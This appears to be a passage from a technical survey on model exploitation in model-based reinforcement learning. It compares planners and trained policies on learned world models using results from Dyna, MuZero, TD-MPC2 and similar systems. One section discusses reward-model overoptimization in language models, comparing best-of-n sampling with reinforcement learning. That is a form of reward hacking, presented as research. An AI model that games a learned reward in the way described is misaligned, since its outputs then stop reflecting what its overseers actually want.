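Real experience can remove an exploit, because the policy keeps trying the overrated action and failing. Suppose a critic has learned the value of 1.5 from the model, and each update from a real failure moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward 0. After four updates the estimate is 0.98, just below the value of the slower push. The policy then needs further updates to bring its choices in line with the new estimate.

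If the model underrates a good action, training may never correct the error. For example, a policy that has learned to avoid a slower push rarely tries it, so its data contain few examples of the push succeeding. Random exploration can eventually supply them, but this kind of exploit may last much longer than one that leads to visible failures.

Continuing to train on imagined data can also undo the correction. This happens in Dyna, a family of agents that update their value estimates with both real and simulated experience. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) propose the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis, which is that updating the values of real states toward the values of simulated ones can produce misleading action values and so harm the policy. If the environment never produces a simulated state,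 real experience never corrects that state's value directly, and each update toward it can bring the same false value back into the estimate for a real state.

In the PushT example, the outcome depends heavily on the mix of real and imagined updates. Suppose training keeps replaying stored failures, each of which moves the glancing push's estimate a tenth of the way toward 0, while each imagined push moves it a tenth of the way toward 1.5. With one imagined update for every real one, the estimate settles at about 0.75, and the slower push has the higher estimate. With four, it settles between 1.13 and 1.26, and the glancing push keeps the higher estimate however long training lasts. Many agents rely on simulated experience because they can generate so much of it, which makes real corrections a small part of their training.

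Aminmansour and colleagues sort Dyna agents by whether the model simulates forward or backward in time and whether an update covers one step or several. Three of the four combinations update the values of real states toward those of simulated ones. The fourth starts from a real state, simulates several steps back to states that might have led to it, and updates their values toward that of the real state. If the model produces an impossible earlier state, the false value is assigned to a state the agent will never have to act in. Their experiments support the hypothesis that updating real states toward simulated ones can mislead the agent, and they consider the fourth combination a promising way to make Dyna agents less sensitive to model errors.

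#### The model is repaired and the policy retrained

Correcting the model does not change a policy until the policy is trained again. Suppose new data lower the predicted value of the glancing push from 1.5 to 0. The policy's weights have not changed, so it still makes the push 99% of the time. It can keep making the push even after retraining if the imagined rollouts rarely include this angle, because the new prediction then has little influence on training.

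An exploit that training has strongly reinforced is also slow to unlearn at first. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, in the standard parameterization, the gradient of the expected return is

p(1 − p) × (difference in value between the two actions).

With a value difference of 1, the gradient is 0.25 when both actions are equally likely but only 0.0099 when the exploiting action has probability p = 0.99. Gradient updates from the exploiting policy therefore start about 25 times smaller than those from an undecided one. Retraining from random weights avoids this problem, but the policy then has to relearn everything else. One training run for the humanoid used eight H100 data-center graphics processors.

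The retrained policy may then find another error. The humanoid needed seven rounds of repair, and each began after a policy had found a way to earn false rewards in the latest model. *WoVR* updated the model once, between two stages of training, and its final policies were much better than those trained without the update.

#### The model is repaired under a planner

A planner can use a repaired model at its next decision. It scores the glancing push at 0 and the slower push at 1, so it executes the slower one. It needs no retraining because it stores no learned preference between the two.

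The planner has this advantage only from the time the corrected model is ready until a retrained policy is ready. Before the repair, replanning still relies on the faulty prediction. The delay may hardly matter if retraining takes an afternoon, but it matters more when the agent keeps acting in the meantime or when repairs are frequent.

Policies and planners have to be compared after the model is repaired rather than removed, because a planner cannot act without a model. A policy that keeps an exploit after the model is removed can still do everything else it learned.

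### Whether a planner's own failures repair its model

The planner's advantage depends on whether repairing the model works. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tested an obvious repair, starting from DINO-WM with a planner that follows the model's gradients. On 50 new PointMaze tasks, this planner kept reducing the predicted distance to the goal while the real distance hardly fell. When CEM used the same model, the predicted and real distances were almost the same.

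This result differs from Younger's, where planners with and without gradients were about equally optimistic. It is also more favorable to CEM than Jia and colleagues' Metaworld results, in which CEM's plans mostly did worse than predicted. How much a search exploits the model's errors depends on the task and the model as well as the search method.

The first repair, called Online World Modeling, runs the gradient planner, executes its plans in the real simulator and adds the true outcomes to the training data. It then fine-tunes the model and repeats the process. The planner would use each new version of the model immediately. Amigo and colleagues did something similar with policies that exploited model errors.

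The second repair, called Adversarial World Modeling, needs no new outcome data. For each recorded transition, it finds a small change to the state and action that worsens the model's prediction, then trains the model to predict the original outcome despite the change. This makes the model less sensitive to small differences in its input, so a planner that follows gradients encounters fewer misleading ones.

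| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After training on its own plans | After adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |

Training on the planner's own plans made no difference on two of the three tasks. On PointMaze it raised success by 20 points, but the gap between predicted and real distance did not shrink. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* concludes that the irregular shape of the planning objective is a more likely cause of the gap than missing data. Adversarial training smoothed that objective and also reduced the gap.

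A repair to the model helps a planner immediately, but only if the repair works. In this experiment, correct data about past exploits did not stop the planner from finding other plans that the model overrated. The humanoid results look more encouraging for this kind of repair, but they come from a different model and task, and they include no success rate for a policy trained without the repair. They don't show that models are easier to repair for policies than for planners.

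### What planners keep, and what tests can catch

Many planners also use a critic to estimate the value of the state at the end of each plan. If the critic learned from the old model's rollouts, its false values remain after someone corrects the transitions. In the PushT example, the repaired model might correctly predict where the block goes after a glancing push, while the critic still gives that position a high value. The planner would then keep choosing the push until the critic was retrained, just as a policy would until it was retrained.

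Warm starts are usually less of a problem. A planner that starts from its previous plan or a trained policy's proposals may start with an old exploit, but it scores that plan and the others with the repaired model and can reject it. The exploit persists only if the search stays so close to its starting point that it never tries a better plan.

Stored data can preserve an exploit less directly. If a system trains a policy to imitate its planner's saved actions, the policy learns the planner's old mistakes and may later propose them as starting points for planning. Saved value estimates cause a similar problem when a critic trains on them. Records of what really happened are safe to keep and necessary for a repair, but anything the old model predicted has to be replaced or recomputed.

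An advantage of a frozen policy is that people can test the same policy that will later act. A failure on the robot is therefore likely to show up in advance if the tests include the right situations. However, the tests may well miss a rare exploit. Even 20 successes in 20 independent trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The trials also provide little evidence about states they did not include.

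A test of a planner applies only to the model and search settings used. With a larger search budget, the planner considers other plans and may choose differently in the same state. In Jia and colleagues' tests of DINO-WM on Metaworld, a larger search solved about as many tasks as a smaller one, but not all the same ones, so a list of tasks the smaller search solved reliably would have been wrong for the larger one. Fixing the budget and the random seed removes this source of variation but gives up the flexibility that makes planners attractive.

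When a learned model is repaired by fine-tuning, its predictions can get worse in some states. A planner that switches to the repaired model uses it in every state at once, so the planner has to be tested again. A retrained policy also needs new tests, but the old policy can stay in service until the new one passes. Operators can likewise keep a planner on the old model during testing, but this delays the benefit of the repair, which the planner would otherwise get at its next decision.

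## Experiments that set planners against trained policies

Several experiments have run planners and trained policies on the same tasks, but most report only each method's real return, which isn't enough to tell which one exploited its model more. The conclusions we can draw about exploitation depend on what the researchers held equal.

### Both methods on the same wrong model

Alver and Precup gave a decision-time planner and a background planner the same model, with deliberate errors. The task is a small gridworld where the agent must walk to a goal square. They wrote ten models by hand, which differ in where they place the goal. In the first, the goal is so badly misplaced that the policy that is best in the model earns the lowest possible return in the real gridworld. Later models move the goal in steps toward its true position, which it reaches in the tenth.

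For each action available in the current state, the decision-time planner simulates many episodes in which the agent takes that action and then behaves at random, and it picks the action with the highest average return. The background planner optimizes in advance. It uses the model's predictions to update a table of value estimates until they stop changing, then follows the best policy for the model. In this experiment, the background planner therefore optimizes more thoroughly than the decision-time planner.

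Call the decision-time planner's policy π_D and the background planner's policy π_B. Since π_B is the best policy in the model,

Ĵ(π_B) ≥ Ĵ(π_D).

If the model ranks these two policies as the environment does, then J(π_B) ≥ J(π_D), and the inequality reverses if the model ranks them in the opposite order. The results followed this pattern, with the decision-time planner earning more on average over 100 runs with the first five models and the background planner earning more with the last five. The results were similar when the value table stored one estimate for each group of similar states.

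With the first five models, the background planner exploited the misplaced goal in the strict sense, because a better policy was available but the model ranked it lower. The simple planner did better only because it optimized less. A decision-time planner that searched every possible future would find the same policy as the background planner and lose just as much, so the timing of the optimization did not cause the exploitation.

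Alver and Precup then compared agents that learn their own models in larger gridworlds, some with lava to avoid. These agents used neural networks instead of tables. One agent searched its model at each decision and trained its critic only on real experience. The others acted without searching and trained their value networks on real experience, simulated experience or both. Simulated experience slowed these agents down, and training only on simulated experience could keep them from nearing optimal performance. The searching agent performed only slightly worse when its search used 15 predicted steps instead of one.

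The searching agent also did better after the tasks changed. Alver and Precup had expected this, because a background planner's model keeps generating experience that resembles the old tasks until new data correct it. On tasks the agents had never trained on, searching could also improve on the policy they had learned.

These results favor the planner, but the agents differed both in when they optimized and in what data trained their value estimates. The losses from simulated experience fit the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis of Aminmansour and colleagues. A planner whose critic had learned from imagined rollouts would not have had the same protection against such losses. Each agent also collected its own data, and Alver and Precup report only returns from the real environment for this comparison.

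### An exact simulator as a control

Running a planner on both a learned model and a perfect one can show how much it loses to model errors. Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) did this in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* for two simulated bodies, a four-legged "ant" with 8 joints and the humanoid robot OP3 with 20. They gave the planner the true reward function and no critic, so only its predictions of the next state could be wrong.

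They also varied where the search got its candidate plans. CEM started from random actions in some runs and from a network's proposals in others. The network imitates a successful agent's recorded actions and receives the state of the body but not the task. The table shows real returns, averaged over 100 episodes, for tasks where the body must walk forward or backward.

| Task | Random start, exact simulator | Random start, learned model | Proposal network alone | Network start, exact simulator | Network start, learned model |
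|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward | 780 | 280 | 615 | 1,291 | 1,222 |
| Ant, backward | 771 | 108 | 693 | 1,218 | 1,097 |
| OP3, forward | 13 | 9 | 277 | 187 | 338 |
| OP3, backward | 11 | 3 | 318 | 275 | 462 |

Replacing the exact simulator with the learned model lowered the ant planner's score by 500 to 660 points with a random start, but by only about 70 to 120 with the proposal network. Most of the larger loss probably counts as exploitation, since the planner found better behavior when its predictions were correct. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because Byravan and colleagues report the best result from a large sweep of planner settings, and the best settings may differ between models.

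The OP3 results show how easily one could wrongly blame a planner's poor score on its model. On the forward task, the proposal network earned 277 by itself, but adding CEM with an exact simulator lowered this to 187. An exact simulator has no errors to exploit, so the drop must come from the search or its short horizon of 30 steps. Byravan and colleagues suggest that the OP3 tasks are hard to plan for because an episode ends when the robot falls. CEM even did better with the learned model than with the exact one, so prediction errors can't explain its low score.

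The proposal network in this table learned by imitation, and no policy in the table learned by optimizing against the model. The table therefore shows how much model errors reduce planners' performance, but not whether they reduce the performance of policies optimized against the model by less.

#### Turning the planner into a policy

Byravan and colleagues also trained agents from scratch. A planner chose half the actions, and a policy learned from the resulting data with MPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no world model. In the hardest tasks, where the body has to move into one target pose after another, the agent did well with its planner switched on, but the policy alone did no better than one trained without any planning. Byravan and colleagues suspect that the planner's data differed too much from the policy's behavior.

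Adding a second objective, which rewarded the policy for imitating the actions in the data, solved the problem. The policy then performed as well without the planner as with it. We can't tell from its real return whether it exploited the model less, since it may have copied the planner's mistakes. MPO may have removed some of these mistakes, because its critic learned from real outcomes, but Byravan and colleagues did not test this.

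### Controllers that learn from demonstrations

Nguyen and colleagues replaced CEM's search on the model of Maes and colleagues with a trained network that chooses actions in one pass, and the network beat CEM by a wide margin. They tested it on PushT and three other simulated tasks: moving between two rooms, moving a cube with a robot arm, and reaching a target with a jointed arm. They also ran CEM with 12 settings, from 60 to 30,000 imagined rollouts per plan.

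| Task | One-pass controller | CEM with 9,000 rollouts | Best of the 12 CEM settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100.0% | 84.0% | 86% |
| PushT | 84.2% | 82.5% | 90% |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% | 68% |
| Reaching | 99.7% | 70.3% | 76% |

On three of the four tasks, CEM did not come close to the controller, however much it searched. On PushT, CEM's best setting reached 90% but took 35 times as long per episode. With the usual 9,000 rollouts, the two methods did about equally well on PushT. CEM was slightly behind in the tests with 200 episodes but ahead in those with 50, at 89.3% against 84.7%.

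The controller had no opportunity to exploit the model, so this result isn't strong evidence for trained policies. The controller was trained on pairs of states from recorded trajectories, up to 50 steps apart, to predict the action that the demonstrator took in the earlier state. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, so training doesn't reward the controller for choosing actions that the model overrates.

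The controller's success therefore shows that imitation was enough for these tasks, not that optimized policies exploit model errors less. Averaging demonstration excerpts was similarly enough for many of Jia and colleagues' Metaworld tasks. Imitation worked less well for distant goals on PushT, where the controller's success rate fell from 94% for goals 5 steps away to 70% for goals 50 steps away.

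CEM's results are harder to interpret. Its success rate on the cube task stayed at or below 68% even with 500 times as much search, which would be expected if the model ranked bad plans above good ones. But Nguyen and colleagues did not check how known solutions scored, so distance to the goal image may have been a poor way to score plans even when the model's predictions were correct. A gradient-based planner did far worse than CEM, succeeding 2.5% to 32% of the time, but it used default settings that may not suit this model.

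The controller also received new observations more often than CEM. It encoded a new image before each of its 50 actions, while CEM executed 25 actions from each plan and so received a new image only twice per episode. Nguyen and colleagues argue that frequent observation keeps small action errors from adding up, which suggests that CEM would have done better by replanning more often.

*LePlanner* (2026), which introduces the learned controller of that name, reports the opposite for PushT. CEM succeeded in 90% of episodes when it executed five blocks of actions before replanning, but in only 34% when it replanned after every block. The learned controller was much less sensitive to how often it replanned, succeeding in 88% of episodes when it replanned after five blocks and 94% when it replanned after every block. One possible reason for CEM's drop, largely unrelated to model errors, is that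 CEM scores a plan by where it ends, so an agent that keeps replanning over the same horizon can keep postponing its arrival.

LePlanner makes 20 model predictions per plan, compared with CEM's 45,000, and had a higher success rate in every environment tested. But like Chen's comparison in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), this experiment compared complete controllers, so we can't tell which of their differences led to the higher success rate.

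### Replacing the planner with an actor

A closer test would optimize an actor against the same model that the planner searches. *Learning from World Feedback* includes a small experiment of this kind. A simulated robot has to cross a 10-by-10-meter arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The experiment trains four kinds of world model on the same 200 episodes and tests each with a planner that compares 50 sequences of 10 actions.

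| World model | Prediction error | Average reward with the planner | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, as in Dreamer | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Purely learned network | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The planner earned about the same average reward with three of the models, but about 2 to 2.5 points less with the ensemble, whose predictions were the second most accurate. When an actor and critic trained in imagination replaced the planner, average rewards across the four models differed by less than 0.4 points.

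This is what we'd expect if the planner exploited errors in the ensemble and the actor did not. But *Learning from World Feedback* gives only the differences between the actors' rewards, so all four actors could have been equally poor. The paper also doesn't explain why the planner did so badly with the ensemble or report predicted returns, so exploitation is only one possible explanation.

A model can also rank the wrong action highest without doing much harm. In a related test, the model misordered its top-ranked action and the action that was best in the environment 94% of the time. Yet with each of the three better models, the planner reached its goal in at least 70% of episodes. A high rate of ranking errors is therefore a poor guide to how much real return a planner loses.

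#### One frozen model and several optimizers

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* comes close to the design this question needs. It freezes one world model and runs CEM, MPPI and a gradient planner on it, scoring plans by distance to the goal or with a learned critic. It then trains other controllers inside the same frozen model. One of them, Deep Model-Predictive Optimization (DMPO), learns with PPO against the same critic as the paper's own controller, over 1,000 training rounds and six random seeds.

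DMPO still evaluates 256 rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for CEM and MPPI, so it is a trained search method rather than a one-pass actor. The study also selects checkpoints with an early-stopping rule, which could discard the later part of training, when a policy is most likely to learn exploits. Measuring exploitation with this design would mean comparing the predicted and real return of each optimizer's chosen behavior, both at the selected checkpoint and after longer training.

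Equal budgets are also hard to arrange. Cai and colleagues matched two planners by counting each gradient evaluation as three rollouts, but the one that used gradients still took 41 milliseconds per decision, compared with 8 for plain CEM, because its steps had to run one after another.

With large video models, the comparison may require too much computation. Amigo and colleagues tried CEM on a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a cube, using the same world model and reward model they had used to train their policy. They reduced each prediction from four denoising steps to one and ran a single round of CEM per action, but real-time control still required at least 16 H200 data-center graphics processors for 128 parallel rollouts. They concluded that a trained policy was necessary for speed, and did not measure whether CEM exploited the model more than the policy did.

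### Both choices from the same state

*Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026) compares a planner with an actor that shares its world model and critic. The actor comes from a Dreamer-style agent and was trained on trajectories generated by the world model. The planner uses MPPI to compare 256 sequences of eight actions over four rounds. Because the simulator can return to a saved state, Tran and Yu could execute both choices from the same starting point.

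They first addressed one source of the optimizer's curse. Their model makes random predictions, so a plan can win the search because its rollouts were lucky. After each search, they rescored the winning plan and the actor's own action sequence with four new rollouts each. This removes the advantage of lucky rollouts, but not errors that appear in every rollout.

One experiment covered 500 decisions from each of 18 saved agents on five Metaworld tasks. In 91% of these decisions, new rollouts in the learned model still predicted that the plan would beat the actor. In the simulator, the plan was better in only about 33% of them. In at least 58% of decisions, therefore, the model predicted an improvement that didn't happen.

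This is the most direct evidence here that a planner chooses some actions over an actor's because of model errors, but it doesn't show how often those choices lowered the real return. Tran and Yu counted a plan as better only if its real return was strictly higher. A single decision may often make no difference to the return, and these ties counted against the planner.

Plans with a larger predicted advantage were still more likely to be better than the actor's choice. Tran and Yu divided the advantage by how much the predicted return varied when the actor's sequence was run repeatedly. The share of plans that really were better rose from about 24% in the tenth of decisions with the lowest ratios to 42% in the tenth with the highest, so even there most plans did not improve on the actor's choice.

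Tran and Yu let each method control the agent for 50 steps from 1,800 saved states to see whether the mistakes accumulated. They also tested a gate that executes a plan only if its predicted advantage is more than twice the variation in the actor's return.

| Method | Successes among 1,054 states where the actor failed | Failures among 746 states where the actor succeeded | Net change in successes |
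|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the gate | 25 | 31 | −6 |
| Planner with the gate | 44 | 13 | +31 |

Without the gate, the planner had six fewer successes than the actor in 1,800 attempts, a difference well within chance. On this measure, a planner that often overestimated its advantage did about as well as a policy trained in the same model. The gate increased recoveries and reduced new failures.

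The experiment still doesn't settle which method exploits the model's errors more. The actor had many updates to optimize against the model, while the planner had four rounds of search. The actor also shaped the model's training data, so predictions may be more accurate for the actor's usual behavior than for an unfamiliar plan. The planner's advantage is measured relative to the actor, so it would not reflect an error that both exploit.

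Planning also changed what the actor learned. In a separate experiment on three difficult manipulation tasks, Tran and Yu used the planner only to collect training data and tested the actor alone. Average success was 8% for the basic agent, 32% with an ungated planner and 53% with the full, gated method. Bad plans can therefore affect a policy through its training data, but here even the actor trained with ungated planning did better than the one trained without planning.

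### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Researchers have made a more controlled comparison with language models, where the learned object is a reward model instead of a world model. A reward model is a network that scores text, usually after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model's weights to raise the scores of its answers. Best-of-n resembles planning because it selects anew for each question, while reinforcement learning produces a trained policy.

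*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared search at decision time with a trained policy. Because collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, the experiments used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models on preference labels it generated. Both methods optimized a small model's score, and the large model's score was treated as the true quality of the answers. Each method therefore had both a predicted and a true score, which the world-model experiments mostly lack.

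They measured how far each method had moved from the original language model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new policy is to give an answer than the old one, taken over the new policy's answers. With d = √KL, these curves fit the gain in real score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ by method and depend on the size of the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, as further optimization starts to select for errors more than quality. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it peaks at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

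#### What the KL divergence measures

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows directly from n if no two answers have the same score. Let u be the share of the original model's answers that score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to return this answer as the original model is to write it. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-n returns gives

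KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62. For n = 9,000, the number of plans in one CEM search on PushT, it is only 8.1. In the invented example above, the real score would peak at about n = 147.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain. KL measures every change in the policy's answers, including changes that don't affect the score, so comparing the two methods at equal KL misleadingly makes reinforcement learning look less prone to exploitation.

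Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 answers then scores about 2.5 above the average, at a KL of 3.6. Now suppose a trained policy reaches the same scores but also always opens with the same phrase, one of 16 that were equally common before training and don't affect the score. This adds ln 16, or 2.8, to its KL, bringing it to 6.4, even though the policy has optimized the score no harder than best-of-100 did at 3.6. If we compared the two methods at equal KL, the search would therefore have optimized the score harder than the policy.

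Matching the methods on predicted score avoids this problem, and when Gao and colleagues did this, the methods looked much more alike. At first, reinforcement learning had a larger gap between predicted and real score than best-of-n, but with more optimization its real score peaked higher. Which method seemed to exploit more therefore depended on how far the optimization had gone.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that the true quality of best-of-n's output can fall when n is large and the reward model is imperfect. They also give a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee doesn't get worse with more samples. The losses of best-of-n therefore come from its selection rule rather than from searching at decision time.

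### How a reward model differs from a world model

These results apply only partly to world models. Best-of-n takes all its candidates from the original language model, so even a badly overrated answer is one the model might have written anyway. This is more like choosing among stored demonstration excerpts than like CEM, which can move far from where it started and has no comparable limit on that distance for a given number of samples.

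A reward model also scores a finished answer whose text is known exactly, so an error in the score enters only once, whereas a world model's errors compound along a rollout.

How fast these errors grow depends on the model's Lipschitz constant, K. If two states are a small distance x apart, the model's predictions for them are at most Kx apart. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most ε. After h steps, the predicted state is off by no more than

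ε(1 + K + K² + … + Kʰ⁻¹).

For ε = 0.01 and a 15-step rollout, the limit is 0.05 if K = 0.8, 0.15 if K = 1, and 0.72 if K = 1.2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the resulting value error stays finite over an unlimited horizon if γK is below 1. With K = 1.2, meeting that condition requires a discount γ below about 0.83, much smaller than agents normally use.

*On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound on how much return a policy can lose, with one term for errors in the learned dynamics and another for errors in the learned reward. The multiplier on the dynamics error stays the same or grows as the learned dynamics, the learned reward or the policy becomes more sensitive to small changes in the state.

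The policy's sensitivity matters because an actor chooses each imagined action from a predicted state. If that state is slightly wrong, a sensitive actor may choose a different action and move the rollout further from what would really happen. A planner that evaluates a fixed action sequence avoids this problem within a single plan, since its later actions don't depend on the predicted states. But when it replans, a small change in the observed state can lead to a very different plan, whereas a smooth policy would change its action only slightly. The bound is a reason to prefer smooth policies to abrupt ones, but not to prefer trained policies to planners in general.

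## Keeping the optimizer near the data

A learned model predicts best for behavior like that in its training data. How far a method can depart from that behavior may therefore matter more than whether it optimizes during training or at every decision. On this explanation, CEM did badly on Metaworld because it could choose action sequences that no demonstration contains, and a policy with the same freedom would also have done badly. If this is right, restricting either method to familiar behavior should reduce exploitation, and planners and policies under equal restrictions should exploit the model's errors about equally.

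### A penalty on unfamiliar plans

An early way to restrict a planner was to change its score. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, used

penalized score = predicted return + α · log p(plan),

where p measures how common such a trajectory was in past experience and α sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is very low for unfamiliar trajectories, so a strange plan wins only if its predicted return is much higher than that of a familiar one.

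A simulated chemical reactor illustrates the problem. Three valves control two feeds and an output stream, and the task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. A model was trained on data from conventional controllers pursuing random targets, and a gradient planner then used the model to find a schedule of valve settings. Without a penalty, the plan changed the valves abruptly, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction, with its pressure exceeding the limit of 300 kilopascals. The conventional controllers could do the same task. The planner also carried out its whole schedule without feedback, so it could not correct the error.

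To apply the penalty, Boney and colleagues train a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove random noise from recorded trajectories. For noise with standard deviation σ, the best possible output g(x) for a noisy input x satisfies

g(x) − x = σ² × slope of log p(x),

with p now describing the noisy data. The network thus moves its input toward more familiar data, and the planner subtracts the squared length of this move from the score. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. The network then turns x into 0.8x, so the penalty is 0.04 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 5.

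The length of the move does not always measure familiarity well. If the data form two equal clusters far apart, the slope of the density is zero at the midpoint, so a plan there gets no penalty despite having almost no data nearby. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, make a related objection to using the denoising penalty in searches without gradients. Their network instead outputs an energy, which equals −log p plus a constant, and the planner subtracts α times the energy of each imagined transition.

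Both papers tested planning on Half-cheetah, a simulated running body, with ensembles of models trained for 300 episodes. The table shows average real returns.

| Search method | No penalty | Denoising penalty | Energy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 10,955 | 12,967 | 13,052 |
| Adam, which follows gradients | Failed | 12,796 | Not tested |

The returns had standard deviations of about 3,000, so CEM's improvement is uncertain and the difference between the two penalties is not meaningful. Adam's improvement is much clearer. Its actions drove the simulator into unstable states without the penalty, but it did about as well as CEM with it. Neither penalty helped on simpler tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the model was already accurate after a few episodes.

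The restriction can also limit exploration. With the energy penalty, an agent learned to run well from less than 17 minutes of experience, but methods without the penalty did better after longer training. Boney and colleagues suspect that their agent explored too little. A planner that avoids unfamiliar behavior collects little data about it, so its model may never become accurate there.

### Starting the search from a policy

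A planner can also stay near the data by starting from a policy's proposals. Suppose it draws n actions from a policy and executes the one with the highest predicted value. If the policy proposes a badly overrated action 1% of the time, the candidates include it with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 5% for five proposals but over 99% for 512, so a large search removes most of the restriction. CEM and gradient planners can also move away from the proposals they start with.

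Starting from the planner's previous plan may make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that the search then continues optimizing an already optimized plan, so it optimizes each action more in total.

MuZero uses a policy throughout its search. At each branch of its tree, it explores the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the current estimate of the action's value, and P(a) is the probability that the policy gives it. N is the number of visits to all actions at that branch, N(a) is the number of visits to this one, and c is about 1.25. An untried action with P = 0.5 gets a bonus 50 times as large as one with P = 0.01. But the bonus for an untried action grows with N, so a long enough search tries even unlikely actions. If the model overrates one of them, its high Q then leads the search to visit it more.

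*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this policy prior keeps the search where the model is accurate. It compared the rewards the model predicted with those the environment gave, for short action sequences in a pole-balancing task, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The error tended to be larger for sequences MuZero was less likely to take. In pole balancing and Lunar Lander, early models also made large errors about policies that the same agent learned later.

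The researchers then replaced the prior with one that gave every action the same probability. Search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In pole balancing it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with an exact simulator. With the original prior, a large enough search improved on the policy alone in pole balancing and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

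A prior helps even in an exact simulator, because it directs the search to promising actions sooner. He et al. therefore also measured the model's errors along the paths the search visited, using pole-balancing agents early in training. The errors were smaller with the learned prior than with the uniform one. This directly supports the explanation that the learned prior keeps the search where the model is more accurate, although the measure doesn't distinguish overrated actions from underrated ones.

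The complete failures are weaker evidence, because the search without a prior may have failed partly from depending on predictions many steps ahead. To isolate the model, the researchers estimated values at the ends of branches with random rollouts instead of MuZero's critic. In Lunar Lander, they allowed planning up to 128 steps ahead, although the model's training covered only 10.

### Limiting a trained policy

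The same restriction can apply during policy training. Let μ be a policy that imitates the data, and let Q(a) be the predicted value of an action. Instead of maximizing Q alone, training can maximize

average Q(a) − β · KL(π‖μ),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from μ. In each state, the best solution is

π(a) ∝ μ(a) · e^(Q(a)/β).

A penalty prevents exploitation only if it is strong enough for the size of the model's error. In the PushT example, the model assigns a value of 1.5 to a glancing push that is really worth 0, and correctly assigns 1 to a slower push. Suppose the data contain the glancing push 1% of the time and the slower push otherwise. The trained policy then uses the glancing push 1.6% of the time with a penalty weight of β = 1, and 60% of the time with β = 0.1.

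The formula gives the same result whether the glancing push's value of 1.5 is correct or an error in the model. If it is correct, a strong penalty would keep the policy from using a good action merely because the demonstrators rarely used it.

Pessimism instead lowers predicted values where the model or critic seems uncertain. The usual sign of uncertainty is disagreement between networks, such as Marino and colleagues' two critics. Suppose five critics value the glancing push at 0.5, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5, and all value the slower push at 1. The glancing push has the higher average, 1.5, but subtracting one standard deviation, 0.68, reduces its value to 0.82, below that of the slower push. However, networks trained on the same data can easily make the same mistake. If all five critics had valued the glancing push at 1.5, the standard deviation would have been zero and pessimism would not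 have lowered its value.

Disagreement among the critics does give some indication of real errors. Spieler and Behnke found that a trained agent on Dog Run tended to have larger value errors in episodes where its critics disagreed more. The rank correlation was 0.68 both when the policy acted alone and with a sampling planner, and 0.46 with their gradient planner.

Using the signal is harder, because the same setting is much more pessimistic on tasks with larger rewards. The planner subtracts 0.01 × average × standard deviation of the critics' estimates. If the critics average 100 with a standard deviation of 5, the penalty is 5, or 5% of the value. If all rewards are ten times larger, the penalty is 500, or 50% of the value.

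This may explain what happened when Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to TD-MPC2 after training. On Reach, a simulated humanoid task with far larger returns than the others, the average return fell from 5,037 to 399. The average on the other seven humanoid tasks fell only from 150 to 133. When they added the penalty to BMPC, an agent that builds on TD-MPC2, the return on Reach fell from 4,125 to 2,279, but the average on the other seven tasks rose from 289 to 370. Pessimism can therefore greatly reduce real return if its strength doesn't suit the task.

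### When the planner collects the data

In TD-MPC2, a planner and an actor depend on each other. For each decision, the planner usually runs six rounds and considers 512 three-action sequences in each. The actor proposes 24 of these, and the planner draws the rest from a distribution that starts from the previous plan. The planner scores each sequence by adding its three predicted rewards to the critic's estimate for the state that follows, assuming the actor chooses the next action there. The agent executes the first action of the resulting plan and stores what happened.

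The actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic learns from the stored experience, with the target

observed reward + γ · Q(next state, actor's action).

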